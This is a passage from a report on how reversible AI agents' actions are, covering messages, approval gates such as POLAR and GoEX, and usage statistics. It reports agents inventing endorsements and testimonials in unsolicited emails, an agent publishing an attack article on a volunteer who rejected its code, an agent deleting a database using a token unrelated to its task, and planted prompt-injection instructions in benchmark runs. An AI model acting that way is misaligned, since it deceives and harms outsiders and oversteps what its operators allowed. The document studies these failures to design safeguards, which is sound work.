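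If nobody has read the Slack message, deleting it undoes the mistake for practical purposes. Once a reader has acted on it, Waghmare and Sufi are right. Deleting a false notice doesn't reinstate a delivery that a driver cancelled because of it. If people have read the message and done nothing, deletion doesn't restore the earlier state, but there may be no harm to repair. Slack doesn't normally show a sender who has read a message, so a company deciding in advance what its pipeline may send should assume that people will read it.

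Some of the disagreement is about the word "outsiders". A message to colleagues may not be a disclosure in Waghmare and Sufi's sense. It would probably still fail their test for exact restoration, but a quick correction could make it R2 (compensable).

Deleting a sent message can go wrong even when the service allows it. Patil and colleagues point out that a general command to delete Slack messages doesn't automatically undo sending one, because the command may need to specify how many messages to delete. If the pipeline gets the number wrong, it could delete messages that people still need.

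### Alerts that nobody meant to send

Many services send messages as a side effect of other changes. Suppose a scheduling assistant moves a meeting from 3 p.m. to 4 p.m., and the calendar service emails all twelve invitees, two of whom work for a client. The assistant can move the meeting back with one command. Waghmare and Sufi's definition of R1 (restorable) would normally exclude a change that outsiders have seen, but their convention ignores the alerts, so this change could still be R1.

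But if every such alert counted as a disclosure, most changes to shared calendars and documents would fail the test for R1, and the pipeline would need permission for routine work.

The paper's review of its own labels suggests how much depends on such choices. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches. He put 67 in a higher class than their draft label and six in a lower one. Of the 31 tools with a draft label of R1, one kept it. The paper attributes the differences partly to assumptions about what outsiders might observe and who can carry out the recovery. A single AI-assisted review can't show which labels are right.

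When the assistant moves a calendar meeting, what the alert contains and how soon the assistant reverses the change probably matter more than whether anyone intended the alert. If the assistant moves the meeting back within a minute, a second alert corrects the first, and R2 seems to fit better than R1 or R4. If a client has already changed a train ticket, someone has to pay for the change. An alert that shows the client a meeting title such as "Options for ending the contract" discloses as much as an email would.

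### Emails from the AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives AI agents computers, email accounts and a shared goal, then publishes what they do. In 2025, its agents sent two large batches of unsolicited email.

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks in autumn, promoting a benefits eligibility checker and a daily puzzle game. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. This second error, rather than any limit set by Sage, reduced the blast radius to perhaps a tenth of the attempts.

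Most of the emails contained false claims. The charity Heifer International had replied to two of the agents, declining the benefits tool both times. One agent told the others that the reply was "social proof", and the agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it over dozens of emails. By the end, one wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. In the emails about the game, agents made up teacher testimonials and player numbers.

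Sending a correction to the few dozen recipients would have taken little effort. Heifer also had an interest in one, because the agents had falsely claimed its endorsement. AI Village's account mentions an instruction to the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, but no corrections to the people who had received false claims.

AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that ten agents spent 22 to 26 December on that goal and sent hundreds of emails thanking software developers and teachers. Dan Abramov, a well-known programmer, replied that spamming people was not a kindness. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop," but the emails had already been sent.

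In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct how one email was sent. On Christmas Day, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in the public record of a code change. It typed the address, subject and text in separate sessions and sent the email about six minutes after first reporting that it had found the address. Pike responded furiously in public.

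The email to Pike contained no obvious false claim to correct. The mistake was sending it, and an apology would have been another unsolicited message. Any remedy had to come before sending, but nobody stepped in during the six minutes when the agent's log showed an unsent email to a named stranger. The agent used the ordinary Gmail website and confirmed each email by looking for the "Message sent" notice, where Gmail also puts its undo link.

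Each email did little harm by itself, though the few minutes spent reading it are a poor measure of what bothered Pike. If 300 people each spent two minutes on one, they lost ten hours in total. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison that he expected the wasted time to be "pretty minimal", but acknowledged that recipients had reacted more negatively than his team had predicted.

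The emails went out one at a time, so stopping the agents could still protect anyone they had not yet reached. The agent that wrote to Pike sent its emails at 10:14, 10:28 and 10:43 on Christmas morning, California time. Sage banned unsolicited email on 26 December, four days after the batch began, by messaging the agents and changing their standing instructions. Binksmith said his team probably should have done this during the autumn batch.

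Willison first thought an instruction was a weak remedy compared with closing the agents' email accounts. He then realized that an agent with a web browser could open a free account elsewhere. Sage could have restricted which websites the agents could reach, but that would have worked against its aim of testing them on real-world tasks.

### An article about a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In February 2026, a coding agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in contributions. The agent replied with a link to an article on its own website that attacked Shambaugh by name (Willison, 2026). In the article,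 the agent accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

Shambaugh rejected the code with very little effort, but he spent hours on the day the article appeared writing and publishing his own account in the hope of getting ahead of it. In a later post on The Shamblog, he judged that this had worked "for now". He already understood how such agents operate and had the time to respond, advantages that most people would lack.

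Any number of people could read the article. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its article and not to his reply. Someone who reads only the accusation has no reason to look for a reply.

The agent's owner could have removed the article at any time. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the anonymous owner said he had not reviewed the article before it appeared and normally answered the agent's questions with instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the complaints, he told the agent to "act more professional". The agent posted an apology but left the article online, and the owner kept the agent running for six more days.

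Shambaugh isn't certain that the agent acted alone. He gives a 75% chance that it wrote and published the article without direction, 20% that its owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. The agent's activity supports the first explanation, since it published the article eight hours into a continuous 59-hour stretch of work. But nobody can verify the owner's statement, so the incident is weaker evidence about automated pipelines than the AI Village emails, for which there are logs.

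The owner said he ran the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected his personal data but not Shambaugh. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* argues that an agent is no longer isolated once it can email real people or post to other people's websites.

Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down, but he asked GitHub not to delete its account so that a public record would survive. If someone had quietly deleted everything, readers would have kept their opinion of him, and he would have lost the evidence of where it came from.

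Deleting a post can also mislead readers. The news site Ars Technica published a story about the same events with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written, then removed it and admitted that its reporter had used AI to produce them. Some readers took the removal to mean that the attack on Shambaugh had never happened, so he asked the site to restore the text and explain exactly what was wrong with it. A person published this AI output without checking it, but an automated pipeline could cause the same confusion by deleting a faulty post without explanation.

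### Personal data and advice

Leaked personal data is the hardest case to correct, because the information is usually true. Suppose a clinic's pipeline emails an appointment reminder to one patient and mistakenly attaches the whole patient list, with 3,000 names, addresses and diagnoses. A rule against attachments would have limited the harm, but a cap on recipients would not have, because the email had only one.

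The clinic can ask the recipient to delete the file, and an honest recipient may well do so, but the clinic can't confirm that no copy remains. It can also warn the 3,000 patients, which is often a legal duty, so they can watch for fraud. The patients can change a password or a phone number, but not a diagnosis. If the pipeline had put the list on a public website, the clinic might never learn who had copied it, and so might have no one to ask to delete it.

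Advice that a chatbot shows its own user is a message too. Waghmare and Sufi grade an agent's calls to other software, so a plain answer on a screen has no class in their scheme, even though it may have serious consequences. If a chatbot wrongly tells a traveler that she needs no visa, the company can correct its future answers, but she may already have bought the ticket. The company can warn her only if it kept a record of the answer and a way to contact her. The advice takes effect only if she decides to act on it, but she may be the person least able to tell that it is wrong.

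### The six questions for a message

| Question | An email | A public article |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the prior state? | Nobody can keep a reader's earlier state of knowledge | The same |
| Who has undo authority? | The sender until the message leaves, then only the recipient | The owner of the site or the company hosting it, for the stored copy alone |
| How long is the undo window? | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail, or as long as a company chooses to hold its mail | Until the first person reads it |
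| How long is detection? | Days in the AI Village, until recipients complained | Hours for Shambaugh, because the agent sent him the link |
| What does undoing cost? | A correction or apology, which takes up more of the recipient's time | Hours of writing a reply, often by the person the article harmed |
| What residue remains? | What the recipient learned and did, and any leaked data that nobody can change | The opinions of readers who never see the reply |

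## How the five cases compare

The table below compares an ordinary mistake from each of the five cases: a merge in a private repository, the deletion of a volume under Railway's current rules, a share order that fills in normal hours, a vial of DNA that cannot reproduce, and an email to someone outside the company.

| Case | Who keeps the prior state? | Who has undo authority? | Undo window | Detection time | Cost of undoing | Residue |
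|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | Git | Anyone who may merge, perhaps the pipeline | No fixed limit | Minutes to weeks | A command and a new deployment | Whatever the code did while it was live |
| Cloud volume | Railway | Workspace administrators, possibly the API's user | 48 hours | Minutes if in use, days for an archive | Following a link | The interruption |
| Share order | Nobody; the shares and money have new owners | The exchange, or buyer and seller together | Until the fill, then usually 30 minutes to request a review | Minutes to hours | Fees and any change in price | Effects on other traders |
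| DNA order | Nobody needs to | The supplier, then whoever holds the vial | Until synthesis, then while someone knows where the vial is | Possibly weeks | The price of the order and a delay | Lost time |
| Email | Nobody can | The sender, until it leaves | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail | Often when the recipient complains | A correction or apology | What the recipient learned and did |

An undo window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. Railway allows 48 hours to recover a deleted volume, a trader has half an hour to request a review, and Gmail delays an email by at most 30 seconds. A company that takes three hours to notice mistakes can therefore recover the volume, but it is too late to request a review of the trade or cancel the email. It can still revert the merge, though later edits may make that harder.

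Many companies may need longer than three hours. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent had done the previous day, and only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly. Salt Labs is part of a company that sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. Reconstructing a day's work is also harder than noticing one bad result, but a trader who wants a review has to identify the mistaken fills, which takes some of the same work.

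Fast detection is not enough if there is no time to act. According to *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, PocketOS's founder was monitoring the agent when it deleted the database but could do nothing about it.

### Why the order keeps changing

By some measures of reversibility, a git revert is the safest of the five cases and a DNA order the most dangerous, with the others somewhere between them, but other measures give a different order.

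| What the ranking measures | Easiest case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Putting back the thing the pipeline changed | Code change | Email |
| Cost of the invented mistakes in earlier sections | DNA order, $150 | Code change, $30,400 |
| Worst plausible outcome | Code that never leaves a private repository | DNA that can reproduce |

Ranking the cases by cost almost exactly reverses the expected order. The wrong gene cost $150, the wrong shares $800, the misdirected email $2,150 and the faulty checkout code $30,400. These figures are invented, and different ones could change the order. If somebody had noticed the code fault after five minutes instead of ten hours, it would have cost $650, more than the gene and less than the shares.

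The ranking also depends on who is trying to undo the action. Railway recovered PocketOS's data in half an hour, while PocketOS could do nothing for two days. A laboratory technician can destroy a vial in a minute, but the pipeline that ordered it needs a person to do so. A ranking made for a company's staff can therefore be wrong for its software.

The order of reversibility also changes over time. For 48 hours, an administrator can restore a deleted volume by following a link, while a programmer may need an afternoon to revert a merge that colleagues have since edited. After that, nobody at the company can restore the volume, but the programmer can still revert the merge. A wrong Slack message is as easy to undo as a wrong file only until somebody reads it.

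Published schemes also order the cases differently. Waghmare and Sufi put a message to outsiders in R4 (irreversible), and their definitions would put a small share trade roughly in R2 (compensable). *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through its screens, reverses the two. It classes a mistaken notification as compensable, because the agent can send a cancellation message, and a completed financial settlement as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's test for the message is what the reader still knows, while the test in *Task-State Governance* is whether a further action can offset the effect. By the second test, though, selling unwanted shares would seem to offset buying them, so it is not obvious why settlement belongs in a worse class than the notification.

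One agent run can also have several effects that differ in how reversible they are. In September 2026, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer the reviewer's pickup address, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. The reviewer might have been able to cancel the sale, but the buyer would still have known the address.

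### Closing a browser tab

Waghmare and Sufi used a much simpler action to test how much the circumstances matter. They wrote a draft in a web form, closed the browser tab and tried to get the draft back, either by opening the page's address again or by using the browser's command for reopening a closed tab. They did this in Chromium (the basis of Google Chrome), Firefox and Safari, with five versions of the form that differed in how the page saved the text.

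| How the page saved the draft | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, saved in storage that lasts only as long as the tab | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, saved on the computer after every edit | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
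| Plain text box, saved on the computer after the first edit only | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
| Editor for formatted text, no saving | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The action was the same every time, but its result ranged from complete recovery to complete loss. An agent that closed an unsaved plain text box could undo the mistake with one command in Firefox but not in Safari. An agent without the reopen command would have to open the address again, which recovered the full text only when the page had saved every edit.

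Even when every edit was saved, the draft did not appear after the researchers restarted Chromium or Firefox with a separate *profile* (the set of files in which a browser keeps one user's data). A pipeline that starts each session with a clean profile could therefore lose a draft that a person using the same computer would keep.

The experiment does not show that Safari itself is worse, because the researchers ran Chromium and Firefox without a visible window and controlled them by software, but operated Safari through its ordinary desktop interface. They tested only two drafts for each combination, though repeating every test gave the same results. They did not test drafts that a website keeps on its own servers, as many email services do. An empty text box shows only that one way of recovering the draft failed.

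The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reversibility is a fixed property of a tool. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which depends on the tools available and is known before the task starts. It lists creating a file and deleting it as an example of a reversible pair. But if a colleague has added a page to the file in between, deleting it destroys the page, much as undoing the new table in SQLite destroyed the second writer's row. A ratio calculated in advance is reliable only if nobody else can change or read the result and someone has checked that the undo works in that setup.

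Waghmare and Sufi label closing a tab R3 (hard to recover). R1 (restorable) might be right for a page that saves every edit, and R4 for the formatted editor, so a single label based on the tool's name cannot cover both.

### One call in 125

These difficulties affect any count of irreversible actions, but a rough count is still useful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. A tool call is a single request from a model to other software, such as reading a file or sending an email. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify each call by type of action, based on the call itself and the instructions and conversation around it.

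Claude judged 0.8% of the calls irreversible, with an email to a customer as the typical example. It found that 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and that 73% had a human involved in some way.

In the sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls, or one in 125. If each call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a run of 100 calls would be:

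1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

At a rate of 0.8% irreversible calls, a task of 100 calls would be slightly more likely than not to include an irreversible action if calls were independent. But they are not, because an agent that answers customers' emails sends many and an agent that tidies code may send none. The same rate could come from 8% of runs containing ten irreversible calls each and the rest none, or from 80% of runs containing one each. Anthropic could not link separate requests into sessions, so its data cannot show what share of runs include an irreversible action.

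The 0.8% itself has several weaknesses:

- Anthropic could not read the underlying data, for privacy reasons, so it relied on Claude's judgment and checked it against internal data where it could.
- Claude judged calls one at a time. Emailing a summary of a confidential file can look routine to someone who has not seen the earlier call that opened the file.
- Some calls may have been simulations. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades that Claude ordered took place, and it suspected that many apparent data thefts were security tests.
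- The calls came from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Agents that take many steps contributed more calls than agents that take few.

That last weakness probably lowers the figure, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls and much of that work consists of repeated edits to files. If none of the software engineering calls were irreversible, the rate in all other work would be about 1.6%, or one in 62. The rate in other work would be lower if some of them were.

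The figures for oversight are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic also had Claude score risk from 1 to 10, and the average scores did not track how reversible the actions were. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications scored 3.6, trading cryptocurrency automatically scored 2.2, and sending meeting reminders scored 1.7. A team can usually revert a bug fix but cannot recall a cryptocurrency transfer or a reminder. However, a broken website can easily do more harm than one unwanted reminder. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, and some of the trades may not have been real.

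Another estimate starts from mistakes instead of all calls. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,118 episodes, in 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 90.5% of these, the result was extra effort and lost trust, not irreversible damage. This fits the earlier evidence that code is easy to restore, but it may not apply to agents that trade or send messages. The method also misses mistakes that developers fixed without comment or never noticed, and the unnoticed ones are likely to be the hardest to undo.

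The severity ratings were among the least reliable in the study. Two researchers who rated a sample of 100 episodes agreed on severity for 71% of them, and the AI system that rated the full set matched their final ratings 64% of the time. The 90.5% figure is therefore more reliable as evidence that most mistakes were minor than as evidence that about one in ten was more serious.

### One tool in five

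Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead of calls and got a much higher figure. Their registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Each tool is a command an agent can use, such as making a commit or sending a message.

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
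| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half (115) are in R4. Even among all 536 tools, R4 accounts for 21.5%, about 27 times Anthropic's 0.8%, but the two figures don't contradict each other.

A share of tools counts each tool once, however often agents use it. For example, an agent might have five tools, which read files, search files, edit files, run tests, and send email. Only the email tool is irreversible, so 20% of the agent's tools are irreversible. If the agent makes 125 calls to finish a task and only the last one sends email, 0.8% of its calls are irreversible.

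The two studies also judged different things. The registry normally starts from the most serious effect a tool could have. A tool that can run any command on a database is R4 because the command might destroy the data, even though an agent may mostly use it to change single rows. Anthropic had Claude judge each call as the agent actually made it, but Claude would not normally have seen how long a cloud provider keeps deleted data, so it could have judged a deletion to be more or less reversible than it was.

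Weighting tools by popularity does not always make the risky share smaller. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Tools that change something outside the model, such as by editing files or sending emails, made up 36.0% of the tools but 64.8% of downloads. Most of those changes may be easy to undo, and downloads are a poor measure of use, since someone can download a tool once and call it thousands of times or never. Download figures also existed for only about a fifth of the servers. Still, Stein's result shows that counting tools can understate how much agents act as well as overstate it.

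### How settled the labels are

The 21.5% also depends on who assigns the classes. Waghmare and Sufi call their labels drafts, and they compared them with two other sets.

The first comparison used hints that publishers attach to their own MCP tools to mark them as read-only, destructive, or reaching outside a closed system. Waghmare and Sufi assigned R0 to read-only tools and R4 to other tools that reach outside. Of the remaining tools, they assigned R3 to destructive ones and R1 to the rest. The class based on hints differed from the registry's for 118 (24.5%) of the 481 tools with usable hints. It was higher for 85 and lower for 33.

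Part of the difference arises because the hints cannot mark an action as compensable, so all 13 R2 tools in the comparison were misclassified by the registry's standard. The hints also put 154 of the 481 tools, or 32%, in R4, compared with 98, or 20%, in the registry. Ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry had hints marking them read-only, and the protocol warns against relying on hints from a source the user doesn't trust.

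The second comparison was Sufi's AI-assisted review of 148 tools. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 of them, or 50.7%, and 58 of those 75 were at the two ends of the scale:

| Draft class | Tools rated | Tools that kept their class |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 (82%) |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 (3%) |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 (33%) |
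| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 (88%) |

The overall match rate may understate how well the registry's labels match the reviewer's, because the review included every R1 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. If the rates in the table held for the whole registry, about 74% of the labels would stay the same. The share of irreversible tools would rise to about 31%, mainly because Sufi moved 20 of the 33 R3 tools and three of the 34 R0 tools up to R4. The three R0 changes affect the estimate as much as the 20 R3 changes because R0 is by far the largest class in the registry. These estimates rely on the ratings of one reviewer, who is a coauthor of the registry. At least one of the AI system's proposals was also clearly wrong. It rated a browser search command as having no effect, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file.

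Reviewers can agree fairly easily that reading a file changes nothing and that publishing it cannot be undone. They disagree more about actions where recovery costs something, needs another person's help or depends on nobody having looked. Sufi kept only 17 of 80 labels in these three middle classes. A merge in a private repository, a small share trade and the deletion at PocketOS all fall in them, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree about any of these cases.

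## Using reversibility to decide what runs without approval

A company could let its pipeline act alone wherever the pipeline can undo a mistake, and have a person approve everything else. If Anthropic's estimate of one irreversible call in 125 is roughly right, staff would have few requests to review and could read each one carefully. Researchers have built several systems on this idea, and tests so far have given mixed results.

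### Checking the result afterwards

In 2024, Patil and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea, which was to check results instead of approving each action. They argued that a result is often easier to judge than the code that produced it, but conceded that checking the process might be better for something like an audit report.

The GoEX software keeps a table that pairs each action with a command that reverses it. If an action has no entry, a language model writes the reverse command, and GoEX records whether it worked. The model can therefore be wrong about a given action "at most once". One mistake may be acceptable for a Slack message but not for a production database, so developers can also fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to the actions it lists.

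GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. A model can write the reverse command, which GoEX first tests on a miniature database in an isolated environment. Or GoEX can leave the transaction open until the user accepts the result, so the database can still roll it back, as in Gray's account of uncommitted transactions. Rollback is more dependable, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. For files, GoEX uses Git and limits the agent to a single directory.

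When an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues fall back on *damage confinement*, which limits what the agent can reach. GoEX stores the user's passwords and keys outside the model and releases only those for services named in the request. If the user asks the agent to send a Slack message, it gets the Slack key but not the bank key. A similar arrangement might have protected PocketOS, whose agent used a token unrelated to its task. It would not have stopped the AI Village's emails, because sending email was part of the agents' work.

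Patil and colleagues did not measure how often GoEX's undo commands work. Their method also requires someone to check the result while it can still be undone, and the earlier cases suggest this often doesn't happen.

### Searching for a way back

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) moved the check to before the action. Their gate, also called POLAR, looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse the agent's proposed action, and blocks the action if it finds none that is good enough.

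The search relies on a list that a person, the *curator*, writes in advance. For each tool that changes something, the curator records how the change could be undone and gives the record a confidence weight *w* of at most 1. The records fall into five tiers:

| Tier | What the curator records | Score of the step | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses the change exactly | *w* | None |
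| T2 | The same tool can reverse the change while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the number of bags on a booking |
| T3 | Another action makes up for the change at a named loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Changing a flight and paying the difference in price |
| T4 | The change uses up something that cannot be replaced | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| T5 | The effect leaves the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

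Before each call that would change something, POLAR reconstructs the current bookings from the database and the calls already made. It then works backwards from the last proposed call to the first, looking up a way to undo each one and checking that any conditions hold. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. It also blocks any call that has no listed way to undo it.

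Suppose an airline's agent proposes three calls for one passenger. The scores below are typical of those in the paper.

| Proposed call | Way back | Score | Weakest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a bag | Remove the bag | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Move the flight to Tuesday | Move it back and pay the fare difference | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Email the passenger a travel certificate | None | 0 | 0 |

The sequence scores min(0.99, 0.81, 0) = 0, so POLAR blocks it. If the agent proposes the calls one at a time, POLAR allows the first two and blocks the third, so the passenger gets a new flight but no certificate. Gray's transactions were meant to prevent this kind of half-finished work.

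The flight change passes by only 0.01. A weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.10 would produce its score, since 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. If the curator had judged the loss to be 0.12, the score would have been 0.79 and POLAR would have blocked the change. Waghmare and Sufi would probably put the change in R2 (compensable) and ask a person to approve it, unless the company had approved a budget for such fees.

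Scoring a sequence by its weakest step also ignores how losses add up. Ten flight changes that score 0.81 each still score 0.81 together, although the airline or its customer pays ten fees. POLAR calculates a total loss, but uses it only to choose between ways to undo the actions.

### What the gate did to the agents' work

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They ran six small or mid-sized models on 50 tasks in each domain, three times per task, with and without the gate. The *reward*, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent completed the tasks.

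| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change with POLAR, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

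The reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The four models that did worst without the gate improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18. The two strongest models got worse on both airline and retail tasks. This suggests that POLAR would help today's leading models even less, though six models are too few to establish a trend.

Some of the changes may be due to chance. When Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs that had finished without errors, the change was clearly positive in four combinations and clearly negative in four others. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on airline tasks was among those that became uncertain.

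The retail losses may have occurred because POLAR blocked actions that customers often request. It most often stopped agents from returning delivered items, exchanging them or cancelling a pending order, because it counted these as effects that leave the system. Refusing every return would prevent mistaken ones, but it would also make an agent much less useful to a shop.

The airline gains may not come from the search for ways to undo changes. In one test, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact inverses (T1). The airline list contains no exact inverses, so the gate refused almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Each version had its own comparison runs, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't show that the full system did better than refusing nearly everything.

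The 0.80 cutoff matters more in some domains than in others. In a separate set of recorded decisions, 37% of airline proposals could be reversed in a way that met the 0.80 cutoff, and all airline proposals would have passed at 0.50. Every retail proposal passed at both cutoffs. Changing the loss values in the curator's list had a smaller effect on the one model tested this way, moving the reward by at most 0.053 across 58 settings.

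None of these rewards measures harm prevented. Nobody labeled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so the tests cannot show how many mistakes POLAR stopped or how much legitimate work it blocked. A high score also does not mean that anyone wanted the action. For example, adding bags to a stranger's booking is reversible, but an agent should not do it.

The reported results also exclude POLAR's setting that asks the user for confirmation instead of refusing. Kang and colleagues withheld the results for that setting because their records conflicted. The setting checks whether the user has already agreed by searching recent messages for words such as "sure" and "okay", so it could mistake an answer to a different question for consent.

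### A ratio that can hide the irreversible step

*Revisable by Design* instead uses a "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's available tools whose actions either change nothing or can be exactly undone. An agent with 99 reversible tools and one irreversible tool has a ratio of 0.99, but under POLAR's rule, any sequence that calls the irreversible tool scores zero.

The ratio ignores how often the agent uses each tool, but the paper still uses it to derive a minimum number of actions that cannot be undone for free. For a run of *n* steps at a ratio of ρ, that minimum is (1 − ρ) × *n*, which holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. The agent described earlier had five tools and a ratio of 0.8, and it sent one email in 125 calls. The formula predicts at least 25 such actions for that run, but the email was the only one.

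The ratio was designed to estimate how hard it would be to change a task partway through, not to decide which calls need approval. For approval, the least reversible step is a better guide, provided the approval gate checks each call separately. In a run with 99 reversible steps and one irreversible step, a person would be asked once. If a company instead required approval for any task containing an irreversible step, it would have to review the whole task before it started, possibly without knowing what that step would be.

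### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested their gate on recordings of agents working on two benchmarks, checking which of the recorded calls it would have paused for approval. In 1,209 of the runs, the agent had only its ordinary task. In the other 949, the material the agent read contained planted instructions meant to make it do something its user did not want.

They could match 29 successful attacks to a particular call. They compared several rules, including one that paused every call that changes something:

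| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility gate, treating web pages as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate caught 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule but made nine more approval requests on harmless runs. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but the request goes to an outside server and can carry private data with it. Once an agent has read any data, the gate therefore treats every call that could send something out, including a web page fetch, as R4 (irreversible), unless the company has approved the destination. Without this treatment of web pages, the gate caught no more attack actions than the read/write rule (last row).

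The result supports checking separately for disclosure, including disclosure hidden in an apparently harmless call, but it does not support the hope that reversibility would reduce interruptions. The gate triggered about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run, almost exactly as many as the read/write rule. Of 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request, compared with 118 under the read/write rule.

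One reason may be that the recorded tasks contained few actions the agent could restore. Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving a copy before each addition to a private file, which would have made that action R1 (restorable). Only 15 of 59 such additions met the conditions, and one of those was in a harmless run, so saving copies removed one of the 1,904 requests. The recordings covered simulated office work and customer service. Results might be better for coding agents, whose edits are mostly restorable.

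The study has other limits. All the recordings come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers left out 18 successful attacks because they could not tell which call had carried them out, and they classified the benchmarks' 106 tools themselves. No live user answered the requests, so the replay measures how often the gate would have requested approval but not whether people would have answered correctly. It also counts calls that might never have happened if somebody had refused an earlier one. Sufi's own review of the labels behind any such gate also showed that they are far from settled.

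### Agents that undo their own work

A gate can let more actions through if the agent can reliably reverse them afterwards. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies Garcia-Molina and Salem's sagas to groups of agents. When a step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order and uses a map of the dependencies between steps to find what else needs to change. The tests used planning problems such as coordinating a wedding, where cancelling a booking costs nothing, although a real hotel might keep the deposit.

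Chen et al. (2025), in *STRATUS*, built agents that repair faults in cloud services. One agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and, if a measure of the fault's severity worsens after a repair, reverses them without waiting for a person to notice. On two benchmarks, STRATUS fixed problems at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. However, it can only detect harm that its measure picks up, so it might miss the deletion of an archive that nobody is using.

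Many agent programs save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier point in its work after a crash. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that this restores the agent's memory but not the outside world. An agent that pays a bill and then returns to a checkpoint before the payment has no record of paying. It may pay again, and because a language model rarely writes exactly the same request twice, the bank may treat the second payment as new. In the researchers' simulated bank, all ten restored runs made a duplicate payment, while none of the ten runs without a restore did.

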